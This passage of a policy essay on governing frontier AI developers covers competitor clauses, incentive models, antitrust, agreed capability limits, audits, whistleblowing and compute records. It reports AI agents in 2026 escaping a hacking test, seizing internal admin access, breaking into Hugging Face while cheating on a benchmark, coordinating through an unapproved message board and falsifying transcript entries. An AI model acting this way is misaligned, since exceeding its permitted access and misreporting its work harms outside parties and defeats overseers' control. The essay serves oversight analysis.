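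Anthropic's clause started out much narrower. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, a GovAI policy brief (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025), traces it to the company's 2023 policy. That policy allowed looser restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a clearly bad actor heading recklessly towards imminent global catastrophe, and only in consultation with governments. From October 2024, Anthropic could lower its safeguards if another developer had passed one of its capability thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent protections. If it did so, it promised to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate. This clause was looser than OpenAI's, because Anthropic could act on a forecast and did not have to stay more protective than the rival.

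OpenAI's clause appears to still be in force. The company said in May 2026 that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach. Although a rewrite was under way in August, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* still applied the framework on September 1. Anthropic replaced the policy containing its old clause in February 2026, and rivals' conduct has a larger role in the new policy. The texts below from the other four companies date from 2025.

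| Company and text | What a rival's conduct can change |
|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2025 | The safeguards required, on four conditions |
| Anthropic, version 3.4 (2026) | Whether its promises to delay apply, and who must approve going ahead |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | The security around a model, if public models with similar abilities have weaker security |
| Meta, February 2025 | Whether a model counts as Critical, which requires that the catastrophe would not occur without it |
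| Microsoft, February 2025 | The danger rating, which considers what a model adds to existing tools, including models anyone can download |
| Amazon, February 2025 | Possibly the danger rating, which considers what a model adds to public research and tools |

In February 2025, Google DeepMind wrote that its decision to adopt its own protocols might depend on whether other organisations adopted similar ones. It removed that line in September.

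Meta's version is the easiest to miss, because a rival's release can lower a model's rating without anyone at Meta deciding to weaken anything. OpenAI, by contrast, has to announce an adjustment. A drafter who wants to control competitor clauses should therefore check a framework's definition of danger as well as its provisions on rivals.

### The marginal risk argument

The case for these clauses is based on marginal risk. If criminals can get everything they want from the rival's system, the laboratory's filters may protect almost nobody while still costing money and annoying honest customers. Some of those customers may move to the rival, leaving more people with the less safe product and giving its maker more money to build the next one. On this view, a developer that restrains itself alone could make things worse.

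The argument works only if criminals switch to the rival's system. Suppose 100 people want help breaking into hospitals, and the laboratory's filters stop 90% of those who ask its system. If all 100 use the rival's system, the filters make no difference. But if 30 stay with the laboratory's system because they know it better, 73 people get help, including the 70 who switched and 3 who got past the filters. Without the filters, all 100 would get help.

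Williams and colleagues note that people might not switch to the rival's system because they may not know it is more dangerous or may find it harder to use. Two systems with different strengths can also do more damage together than either could alone.

The argument is weaker still for accidents. A system that gives bad medical advice harms more people as more people use it, whatever its competitors do. The argument is also weak for loss of control. If one badly guarded system has a 1% chance of escaping its developer, adding a second, independent system with the same risk raises the chance that at least one escapes to almost 2%.

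A developer must also judge its rival's model and safeguards correctly, often without access to either. Williams and colleagues point out that Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in 2025 under stricter protections while still unsure whether the model had passed the relevant threshold. A company that can't settle that question about its own model will struggle to "rigorously confirm" the answer about someone else's. The developer also has a financial reason to think poorly of its rival's safeguards.

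Even accurate judgements can add up to a large decline. If each developer's safeguards are 10% weaker than the last one's, five steps leave 59% of the original level (0.9^5), though each developer could truthfully say it had made only a small change. OpenAI's promise to stay more protective than its rival keeps its safeguards from becoming weaker than the worst developer's, but the worst developer still determines how far everyone else can weaken theirs.

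One remedy is to measure every adjustment against a fixed starting point, so that the fifth developer would have to justify a total fall of 41% instead of 10%. European transport regulators compare a new system with the best existing ones rather than the worst, and require it to be at least as safe. Williams and colleagues observe that an airline would be unlikely to persuade its regulator to accept weaker safety measures because a competitor had killed more passengers.

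The marginal risk argument is reasonable in a few cases. Guarding a model's files against theft achieves little if anyone can download an equally capable model, and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI seems to allow that comparison for security. The code is less clear about other safeguards. A rule could let developers use the argument for theft but not for accidents and loss of control, where a second careless developer adds to the danger. A company that weakens a safeguard also has a legal problem, because its own framework shows that it knew about the risk.

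### Two older models

The Foresight Institute, a nonprofit that promotes nanotechnology, began drafting its *Foresight Guidelines for Responsible Nanotechnology Development* in 1999. The guidelines cover machines that would build objects molecule by molecule. The main fear was that these machines might copy themselves out of control, so the guidelines call for designs that cannot replicate in a natural environment, for example because they need an artificial fuel.

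Under the guidelines, developers would share the means of making such machines only with those who had agreed to the rules, and insurers could offer discounts to organisations that complied. Anyone who refused would lack the best tools and pay more for insurance. This reverses the incentive in a competitor clause, because the careless developer falls behind. But it works only while the careful developers have something the others need. Refusing to share will not much slow a careless developer that is already ahead. The machines do not exist yet, so nobody has tested the scheme.

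In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised to stop competing with and start assisting any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work) before OpenAI did. The charter suggested that a typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years.

Under OpenAI's promise, two careful developers close to finishing would no longer have to cut corners to beat each other. But the promise does not apply when the leader is reckless, which is the harder case. OpenAI would also decide whether the other project was safe enough and close enough to finishing, and a company with investors and contracts with tens of thousands of customers has strong reasons to decide that it was not. A stronger promise would name an outside judge and say in advance which staff, computers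 and research the company would hand over.

### Punishing unsafe developers and rewarding safe ones

*Mediating Artificial Intelligence Developments through Negative and Positive Incentives* (The Anh Han and colleagues, *PLOS ONE*, 2021) used evolutionary game theory to compare punishment with reward. In this kind of model, players copy whoever is doing well rather than working out the best strategy, so successful strategies spread.

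In the game, pairs of developers race for a large prize, collecting smaller gains along the way. A safe developer pays for precautions and moves at speed 1. An unsafe developer skips them and moves at a higher speed, *s*, but has a probability *p* of a setback that wipes out its gains. Two equally fast developers share the prize on average; otherwise the faster one takes it all.

Suppose *s* is 1.5 and the prize is so large that the smaller gains and the cost of precautions hardly matter. Let a safe developer's average return against another safe developer be 1. Two unsafe developers finish sooner, so each earns 1.5 × (1 − *p*) over the same period. An unsafe developer facing a safe one takes the whole prize and earns 3 × (1 − *p*), while the safe developer gets nothing.

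Two safe developers do better than two unsafe ones only if *p* is above one-third. Below that, the unsafe developers' extra speed more than makes up for the setbacks. But safety spreads only if safe developers also do better than unsafe ones when each is equally likely to meet either type. This requires 4.5 × (1 − *p*) to be less than 1, so *p* must be above about 78%. Between one-third and 78%, developers would all be better off if everyone were safe, yet skipping precautions still spreads.

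The paper then lets safe developers punish unsafe ones, which slows both down. In this example the unsafe developer starts out 0.5 faster, so the punishment must slow it by at least 0.5 more than it slows the punisher. If the punisher drops from 1 to 0.8 and the unsafe developer from 1.5 to 0.7, the punisher wins and safety spreads. If the unsafe developer drops only to 1.1, it still wins.

Effective punishment makes safe behavior spread even when *p* is low. But when *p* is below one-third, punishment does net harm in the model, because slowing everyone down is worse than the setbacks it prevents. Han and colleagues call this over-regulation.

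Rewards work differently because safe developers speed each other up. If each gains a net 0.5 in speed after accounting for the help it gives, a pair of safe developers is as fast as a pair of unsafe ones and has no setbacks. The paper finds that rewards can avoid over-regulation for this reason. But a safe developer facing an unsafe one gets no help and still loses. In the example, safety spreads at a *p* of about 67% with the reward, compared with 78% without it, so much of the problem remains.

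For a rule-maker, the model's largest weakness is that a setback hurts only the developer that took the risk, and not third parties such as hospital patients. If each setback also harmed outsiders by ten times what the developer stood to win, skipping precautions would be worthwhile overall only when *p* was below about 3%, instead of 33%. Punishment that looks excessive to the developers may therefore be justified once third parties count. The model is still useful in practice because it shows that a weak punishment can leave the punisher worse off and the race just as unsafe.

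### Competition law

A company can usually choose its customers, so a laboratory can stop selling tools to a reckless rival, although a dominant company has less freedom to refuse. Laboratories take a greater legal risk if they agree to refuse together. Section 1 of the US Sherman Act forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and courts have long been suspicious of competitors who jointly cut someone off.

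Competitors who act together to restrict competition can violate antitrust law even if their intentions are good. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineers' society defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that low bids would lead to unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court rejected the defence because competitors cannot justify such a ban by arguing that competition itself is dangerous. In *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988), steel producers packed a fire-safety association's meeting with supporters to keep plastic electrical conduit out of the association's standard. The Court held that they could be liable even though plastic conduit might have raised real safety questions.

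These cases leave room for joint safety work. Competitors face less antitrust risk if an independent body sets the standard, anyone who meets it can qualify, and each company decides for itself whether to deal with those who don't. They can ask the Justice Department beforehand whether it would challenge a plan, though its answer does not stop private lawsuits. They may also lobby together for a law, because the Supreme Court protected joint lobbying in *Eastern Railroad Presidents Conference v. Noerr Motor Freight* (1961).

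European law forbids anticompetitive agreements too, but allows some that bring benefits, give consumers a fair share of them, restrict competition no more than necessary and leave much of it in place. Suppliers might be allowed to agree not to supply a developer whose system keeps breaking into hospital networks, but probably not to agree to refuse every newcomer.

A legislature could remove much of the uncertainty by exempting specified safety agreements. The exemption should be narrow, because established developers would gain from a "safety" standard that only they could afford to meet.

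### Agreed limits on capability

Developers could also agree on limits that none of them will exceed. On November 30, 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, proposed limiting how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. The limits could loosen as safety methods and human abilities improve, but a developer would have to show that it had enough safeguards before passing each one. The first limit would depend on whether people can still monitor what models do.

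They suggest measuring *perplexity*, which describes how well a model predicts text. If a model typically gives the correct next word a probability of one in eight, its perplexity is 8, and a lower number means better predictions. Researchers often use the logarithm of this number, called the *loss*. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had published the company's figures about a week earlier and proposed that developers use them to set common limits.

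Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He welcomes the idea, offers to work on shared measures and publishes Anthropic's own figures, but objects to using loss as the basis for a limit. Loss measures only pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, so it does not reflect what the model gains from reinforcement learning afterwards.

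A model's loss can be a poor measure of its capability. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) reports that two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o1, have almost the same loss but score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal measure of overall capability. It also reports that GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but scores 137 to o3's 149. A limit on loss would therefore have stopped the less capable model first. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that OpenAI's graph shows little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart. A limit on perplexity alone would have barely detected some of the fastest progress in the field.

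Kaplan's second objection is that developers could cheat by changing training in ways that worsen the loss without weakening the model. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) give the example of a model built without the letter Z, which could be extremely capable and still predict ordinary text badly. They still think perplexity is harder to game than a promise to write a viable safety case, and that limiting perplexity would help, though less than other ways of slowing development.

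The third objection is that if a limit covered only pretraining, companies would do more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers more likely to produce misaligned models. Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement learning environments and has evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents. Kaplan would therefore also track a finished model's overall capability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research.

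Kaplan is right that loss alone is a poor limit, and Pachocki had already proposed combining perplexity with other measurements. An agreement could set limits on several measures and require a developer to stop when it reaches any one of them. A developer would then gain little by shifting effort from pretraining to reinforcement learning.

Competition law would still matter, since competitors would be agreeing to hold back their products. Kaplan describes limits that laboratories would adopt individually, which is legally safer than a joint contract, but a court can sometimes infer an agreement from public signals. A statute would settle whether such limits are lawful and also bind developers that refused to join. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* calls for government intervention alongside collective action by the laboratories.

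Constantin points out that the Altman and Brockman proposal does not specify where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a developer that broke the rules. Careful developers might keep to such an agreement anyway, but a reckless one could report a false figure and use everyone else's restraint to catch up. Someone outside the companies would therefore have to take the measurements.

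## Finding out what developers are doing

Nearly everything the public knows about conduct inside AI companies comes from the companies themselves. Outsiders can learn more by auditing a company, investigating an incident on site, listening to employees, grading what the company publishes or checking how much computing power it uses. Laws that require incident reports depend on these sources, because an authority can't punish a failure to report an incident it never hears about.

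| Source | What it can see | What it misses | Who pays | Who controls publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal monitoring | Logged actions, within minutes | Anything outside the logs | The developer | The developer |
| External auditors | Whether controls work as described | Dangers the rules do not mention | Usually the developer | Usually the developer, by contract |
| Investigators on site | Raw records of an incident | Events outside the agreed dates and questions | Donors, in the two cases below | The investigators, after the developer's redactions |
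| Employees | Warnings and decisions that never reach a report | Other teams' work | The employee, if it ends in dismissal | The employee and whoever receives the report |
| Public scorecards | Published policies and survey answers | Private conduct | Usually donors | The scorer |
| Cloud records | Chips used, for how long and by whom | The purpose of the work | The cloud provider | The provider, unless a government demands the records |

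### Internal monitoring

A developer's own software can monitor a system continuously, which no outsider can match. For example, OpenAI's monitoring detected the September escape within minutes. In the earlier laboratory example, similar software might have detected the system leaving through the open connection before it reached the hospital.

One difficulty is the volume of material to review. During OpenAI's July incident, about 1,200 AI agents that the company had meant to isolate from one another exchanged over 70,000 messages and files in about five days, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two of the nonprofit's staff wrote it with the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety research group. They also estimated that agents had falsified entries in about 7% of the transcripts they examined, though only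 on a small scale. A developer should therefore keep a copy of its logs where the system under test cannot alter them.

Monitoring software that covers only the runs staff have registered would also miss a group of agents running without people's knowledge. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) summarises a study of the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in early 2026. The study concluded that agents inside these companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment" of this kind.

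Even a good internal warning system depends on managers acting on the warnings. According to a *New York Times* investigation described in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026), OpenAI executives brushed aside internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. Someone who does not answer to a project's managers also needs to see its warnings.

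### The White House accord

On September 29, 2026, President Donald Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, using the administration's new name for AI. The document's own title is *Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities*. webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) quotes and closely paraphrases the text, which commits each company to "four layers of controls and audits":

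1. Internal controls monitor models during training and deployment for dangers such as help with cyberattacks or biological and chemical weapons. They must also ensure that models do not get into other systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator makes its own assessment of the controls.
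4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of these people and ensures that the company fixes what they find.

Banks have organised their risk controls in much the same way for decades, but a bank also has a government supervisor that can read the auditors' work and restrict the bank's business. The accord has no equivalent. Mascellino's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026) reports that it creates no new regulatory requirements. Trump called it morally binding and said the companies should police themselves. The News International's *Trump administration's latest AI move puts six major tech companies on clock* (2026) adds that the original text had no firm deadlines and did not make clear what would happen to a company that failed to comply.

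The companies agreed to deadlines on December 3. By December 31, each will form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a plan for its technical controls. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by January 31, 2027. The commitment about the board is weaker. According to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, each company "will aim to" have the independent committee meet by the end of January. The statement lists SpaceX, while the September reports named xAI, which Elon Musk also runs.

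Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. A company could sign a contract on 31 December, limit the auditor to a few easy questions and hold its board meeting in January before the audit had properly begun. Under the four layers, the findings also go to the board rather than to the public or a regulator.

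The accord is still better than nothing, because several safety frameworks have no external auditor. *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londono, 2026), written for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, calls it in many ways a positive step towards self-regulation that leaves other questions open. Basu reports that Anthropic's chief executive signed it and told reporters it was only "a start". The text of the accord says it may later make sense to turn the commitments into law.

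### Auditors and their clients

An *external auditor* is an outside body that checks whether a developer follows its rules. If the laboratory's rules do not mention software updates, an auditor could truthfully report full compliance while the dangerous connection stayed open. The auditor also has a reason to please whoever hires it.

Factories in the Indian state of Gujarat chose and paid the auditors who checked their pollution, and the auditors often reported readings just below the legal limit when the true figure was above it. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment, run with the state regulator, that changed the rules for a randomly chosen half of 473 plants. Auditors were randomly assigned to these plants, received a fixed fee from a central fund and knew that someone else might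 repeat their measurements. In the second year, more accurate auditors were paid more.

Auditors under the new rules were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant complied, and the plants then polluted less. The experiment changed several things at once, so it cannot show how much of the improvement came from the payment rule alone. Checking an AI developer is also harder than repeating a pollution reading, because there are fewer agreed measurements. Even so, the central fund would be easy to copy. The six signatories could pay into one, and an independent body could assign the auditors.

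Auditors should also choose which records they inspect. If a system misbehaves in 1% of its runs, an auditor who reads 300 runs chosen at random has about a 95% chance of seeing at least one bad run (1 − 0.99^300). If it misbehaves in only 0.1% of its runs, the chance falls to about 26%. Both figures assume random selection, so they don't apply if the developer picks the runs.

### Six days at OpenAI

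METR and Redwood's investigation of the July incident was unusually open. On July 29, METR and OpenAI agreed on seven questions for the investigation. The first six covered which models took part, their instructions, what the agents did, their reasoning, whether they hid their actions and whether they worked together. OpenAI added the seventh, about whether the test itself had contributed to the behaviour.

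The three investigators spent six days on OpenAI's premises, in three visits between July 29 and August 16, and published their report on August 26. OpenAI set the period they examined as June 26 to July 13, and almost all the records came from July 7 or later. That period excluded earlier incidents in training, which went back to May, and the break-in to OpenAI's own infrastructure, which continued after July 13. The investigators also agreed not to assess OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security breach or the company's plans to repair it.

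Because of those exclusions, readers can learn from the report how the agents behaved, but not whether OpenAI should have stopped them sooner or whether it has fixed the problem.

For the first two visits, OpenAI supplied about 285 transcripts, which it had picked by searching for signs of intrusion. The investigators raised concerns about completeness, and on the third visit they received 1,196 transcripts, selected by a simpler search for agents that had used the main message board. Together, the two overlapping sets contained about 1,300 different transcripts. METR estimates that these covered a little over 90% of the relevant agents' activity on the board that week. The investigators substantially revised the report after each return visit, so an investigation that ended after the planned two days would have been much weaker.

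The investigators also could not question the main model involved, because OpenAI had deactivated it and blocked access to it, even for its own researchers. They had to request data from OpenAI because they could not search its systems directly. The transcripts lacked exact times for individual actions, which OpenAI said it could not feasibly reconstruct in the time available.

Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens (the pieces of text a model reads), so the investigators gave much of the reading to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model whose agents had also taken part in the incident. The report describes the analysis agents as often unreliable and says some of their errors probably went uncaught, though it does not suggest that they covered anything up. Ideally, an investigator should have tools from a company that is not under investigation.

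METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, which it estimated was worth roughly $400,000. It is funded by donations and also receives access and tokens from several of the companies it assesses.

OpenAI could redact any non-public information except the broad terms of the engagement. The company limited direct quotations of the agents' reasoning to thirty, down from over a hundred in the private version. According to the published report, OpenAI removed nothing else important to the conclusions, except where noted. The investigators admit that they worried about discouraging other companies from inviting them in, and that this affected some judgement calls in drafting and redaction. They stand by their findings, but investigators who depend on invitations will always face that pressure.

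The US National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates air accidents, has a legal right to enter crash sites and examine records. The law also bars the use of its accident reports as evidence in civil damages cases, which makes companies less afraid to help. A similar body for AI could decide for itself what to ask and when. The rules would also need to require developers to preserve the model and its logs, in a secure form that investigators can use, from the moment they discover an incident.

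### Redactions at Anthropic

METR had more time at Anthropic but less freedom to show its evidence. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff worked there from August 12 to October 29, 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on test scores, computing, staff numbers and use of AI. METR again took no payment but used free tokens.

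The assessment was about how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR concluded that the company was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though 1.3 or 3 times as fast would not have surprised METR. One calculation from test scores gave a speedup of 1.9 times. Including other developers' models lowered that to 1.4, and Bot Mutiny notes that METR offered two different explanations for the gap.

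Readers cannot judge how METR weighed these figures. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers.

That is a respectable reason, since publishing ways to speed up AI research could make the race more dangerous. But it is also commercially convenient, and outsiders cannot tell whether safety or commercial interest decided any particular redaction. METR kept the right to disclose that redactions had happened and whether its findings depended on them. It used this right to publish a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. If METR had lacked that right, readers might have assumed that the published evidence was complete.

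The private material mattered because Anthropic's safety framework has a trigger near a doubling of AI progress. In its public August risk report, the company wrote that AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2". It was less sure in the private version, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). There it put its central estimate just below two and considered that figure more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one of Anthropic's indicators implied a factor of 1.97.

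In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with the company that catastrophic risks from its July models were low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. On November 10, five days after METR published the review, Anthropic stated in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed. The review may or may not have prompted this statement, but the public learned from the review how close the decision had been.

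A regulator could remove much of the conflict by reading the unredacted report. Developers would keep their secrets from rivals, and an official with no stake in the company could decide whether each redaction was justified.

### Employees who speak out

An engineer at the laboratory may know about the open connection months before any auditor arrives. But an engineer who speaks up can lose their job and shares in the company, and confidentiality agreements add to the risk. In 2024, *Vox* reported that under OpenAI's exit agreements, departing employees could lose their vested equity if they refused to promise not to criticise the company. OpenAI then dropped the terms.

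California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act has protected some AI safety staff since January 2026. It covers employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. They may report to the state attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company if they reasonably believe the developer has broken the Act or that its work poses a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. The Act counts a risk as catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do over $1 billion of damage. Large developers must also offer an anonymous internal reporting channel.

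If an employee shows that a protected report contributed to a dismissal, the company must produce clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. This protection is strong, but it may not cover an ordinary product engineer who notices the open connection. California's general whistleblower law covers every employee, but mainly for reports of lawbreaking, and a dangerous connection may be legal. In the European Union, people who report breaches of the AI Act have had whistleblower protection since August 2026. They can usually go public only after official channels fail or if the danger is imminent.

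OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers shows how hard such cases are to judge from outside. On October 9, 2026, the company announced that it had fired Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni for what it called a "breach of trust". OpenAI said that an investigation had found breaches of its rules on sensitive information, and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (Associated Press, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*).

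The three dispute that account and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was how the communication with METR was done, and replied that talking to METR was the job. The three wrote in a letter that they feared what the company said about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

The public evidence does not show who is right. A company needs some confidentiality rules, and a safety researcher can break them. But even if OpenAI applied its rules fairly, colleagues who see three people lose their jobs in a dispute involving an outside evaluator may tell the next evaluator less.

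The case also exposes a gap in California's Act, which does not list outside evaluators among the people who may receive a protected report. A researcher who tells METR about a danger may therefore have less protection than one who tells the attorney general. Legislators could add approved evaluators to the list and protect employees who answer evaluators' questions without asking a manager first.

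### Public scorecards

Scorecards put pressure on companies that never let outsiders inspect their work. The best known is the AI Safety Index from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce risks from powerful technologies. The December 2025 edition graded eight companies on 35 indicators in six areas, including risk assessment, safety frameworks, information sharing and "existential safety", which covers plans for keeping control of AI that matches or exceeds human abilities. Institute staff collected public documents and sent each company a survey, and eight outside experts assigned the grades. Some grades may be out of date because of later changes at the companies.

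| Company | December 2024 | July 2025 | December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C | C+ | C+ |
| OpenAI | D+ | C | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | D+ | C− | C |
| xAI | D− | D | D |
| Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI) | D | F | D |
| Meta | F | D | D |
| DeepSeek | Not graded | F | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | Not graded | Not graded | D− |

Most grades rose, but that is weak evidence that the index changed anyone's conduct, because the indicators and the panel also changed between editions. That same year, the European Union published its code of practice and California passed its transparency law, and both pushed companies to publish more about safety. xAI released its final safety framework a month after receiving a D in July 2025, but it had promised a framework the year before and published a draft in February, so the grade may not have prompted the release.

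If the index has an effect, it is probably on easy steps, such as publishing a policy. No company scored above a D for existential safety in either 2025 edition, and raising that grade would take much harder work.

Companies with good grades also failed to keep their systems under control. Anthropic and OpenAI had the two highest scores, and both reported in 2026 that their models had got into other organisations' systems. Mascellino counts four such cases at Anthropic. These companies may look harder for problems and admit more of them. If a scorecard rewards disclosure, its publishers should state this plainly, because readers will otherwise assume that a company that discloses more is safer.

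### Computing records

Training a frontier model takes so much computing that it is hard to hide from whoever owns the machines. Many developers rent chips from cloud providers, whose billing records already show how many each customer uses and for how long. Heim, Fist, Egan and colleagues (2024) propose in *Governing Through the Cloud* that providers keep such records for regulators, help verify what developers report and, in some cases, enforce rules by withholding service.

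Suppose a rule covers training runs above 10^26 operations, the threshold in the executive order that President Joe Biden signed in 2023 and Trump revoked in 2025. An Nvidia H100 chip running at a realistic 40% of its peak speed performs about 4 × 10^14 operations a second. A run at that threshold would need about 29,000 of these chips for 100 days, and a cloud provider would almost certainly notice a customer that large.

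A developer could split the work among three providers, each of which would see only a third of it, so a regulator would have to combine their records. A rule limited to rented computing would leave a bigger gap, because it would not cover companies that use their own data centres. Google, for instance, trains its models on its own chips, so the rule would miss most of its work. The duty should fall on whoever operates a large cluster, including a developer with no outside customers.

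Billing records also cannot show what a model is learning or whether its safeguards work. Many dangerous activities need far less computing than a large training run, so the laboratory's test, for example, might look like any other small job in them until the hospital called.

The records are most useful for checking a developer's other statements. If a company tells its auditor about twelve large training runs and the computing records show thirteen, the auditor can ask about the extra run. Governments could use the same comparison to check one another's promises, provided they trusted the records.

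## Judging whether conduct was reckless

Investigators can use logs, interviews and audits to establish what a developer did. Judging whether it was reckless also requires assessing what people knew and how good their reasons were. Investigators can turn the definition of recklessness into five questions.

| Question | Where to look for the answer |
|---|---|
| Who knew what, and when? | Alerts, messages between staff, notes from whoever was on call |
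| How large was the risk to outsiders at that moment? | Test results, near misses, a list of what the system could reach |
| What precaution was available, and at what cost? | Engineers' estimates, the price of delay, tools the company already had |
| What justified going on without it? | Reasons written down at the time, deadlines |
| How far did the conduct fall below good practice? | Published standards, the company's own rules, its handling of similar cases |

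It helps to ask these questions about each decision separately, because a company's recklessness rarely comes from a single decision. More often, one team notices something odd and doesn't look into it, a second gets an alert and lets the work continue, and a third restarts the work without knowing what the other two saw. The break-in at Hugging Face went much like this, and OpenAI has published enough about it for outsiders to apply the questions.

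### The Hugging Face incident

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack software. One test used 898 tasks built from real software flaws. *ExploitGym* (2026), the paper that introduced the tasks, argues that developers need to understand models' attack abilities to release models safely. OpenAI turned off the safeguards that protect its public products so that it could measure the models' full abilities. While trying to cheat on the test, the agents left their test environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face.

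The dates come from OpenAI's technical report on the incident.

| 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| Late May | A team at OpenAI sees an agent using an improvised message board, and cases of agents reaching the internet without permission |
| June 27 | A security tool raises an alert. Staff trace it to agents in a hacking test and advise that the test need not stop |
| July 5 | After an outage, staff find that agents have taken administrator-level control of an internal service, and OpenAI opens a security incident |
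| July 7 | OpenAI resumes the hacking tests after making repairs |
| July 11–13 | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| July 16 | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion without knowing who is behind it |
| July 19 | Another alert leads OpenAI to investigate and begin stopping the tests |
| July 21 | OpenAI publicly admits that its models were responsible |

On July 17, still unaware of its own role, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the intruder had affected OpenAI's data.

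The agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, took full control of at least one, obtained working credentials and downloaded four private collections of code. OpenAI (2026) reported that they also got into accounts on four other services, but that it had seen no evidence of broader damage to those services. Hugging Face had to rebuild machines, replace credentials and bring in forensic specialists. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported no sign of tampering with the company's public models, but Hugging Face was still checking whether the intruder had reached customers' or partners' data. The company advised users to replace their access tokens and reported the intrusion to the police. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, later asked OpenAI for $100 million worth of computing to help build defences, according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical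 transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*.

An investigator should judge the risk OpenAI took, which was larger than the harm that followed. Hugging Face hosts over a million models and datasets, which other organisations download and run on their own machines. If the agents had altered a few popular ones, the damage could have spread to people who had never heard of the test.

### Three warnings

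OpenAI published two accounts of the incident on August 26. In the technical report, it wrote that with hindsight some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". Its blog post summarising the report, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), has "should" instead of "could" in the same sentence. The second version comes much closer to admitting fault, but neither is evidence of what anyone was thinking in June.

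The June 27 alert is the most awkward for OpenAI because people investigated it, found agents communicating through an unapproved channel and using it to move around the internal network, and let the run continue. Their best defence is that the test was meant to elicit hacking, and that the activity they had traced was inside OpenAI's own systems.

The strength of that defence depends partly on how many harmless alerts the same tool had raised. Failing to act on one alert would look like an ordinary misjudgement if the tool had raised 300 that year and all the others had been harmless, but much worse if it had raised only three. An investigator should therefore ask for records of the harmless alerts as well as the one that mattered.

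By July 5, the problem was clearly real. OpenAI took the affected service offline, withdrew the agents' credentials, blocked the routes it knew about and told the software's maker about the flaw. It believed it had fixed the problem, according to Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026). The tests resumed two days after the incident was opened, and agents were back on the internet within about a day.

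An honest belief that the danger had gone would be a defence under the *Model Penal Code* and *R v G*. But someone who thinks a repair will *probably* hold also knows that it might not. Under *R v G*, that awareness is enough for recklessness if restarting was unreasonable, so the outcome could depend on how confident people sounded in the message they sent to approve the restart.

Alabama's attorney general has sought this sort of evidence. One of the sixteen requests in the office's August subpoena was for the name of every employee who had ever raised a safety concern about any model test, according to The Next Web's *Alabama wants the name of everyone at OpenAI*. The office is right to try to find out who warned whom, but such a broad demand could discourage employees from raising concerns. The office could probably learn enough by requesting every warning about these particular tests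 and a list of who received each one.

### When staff know and leaders don't

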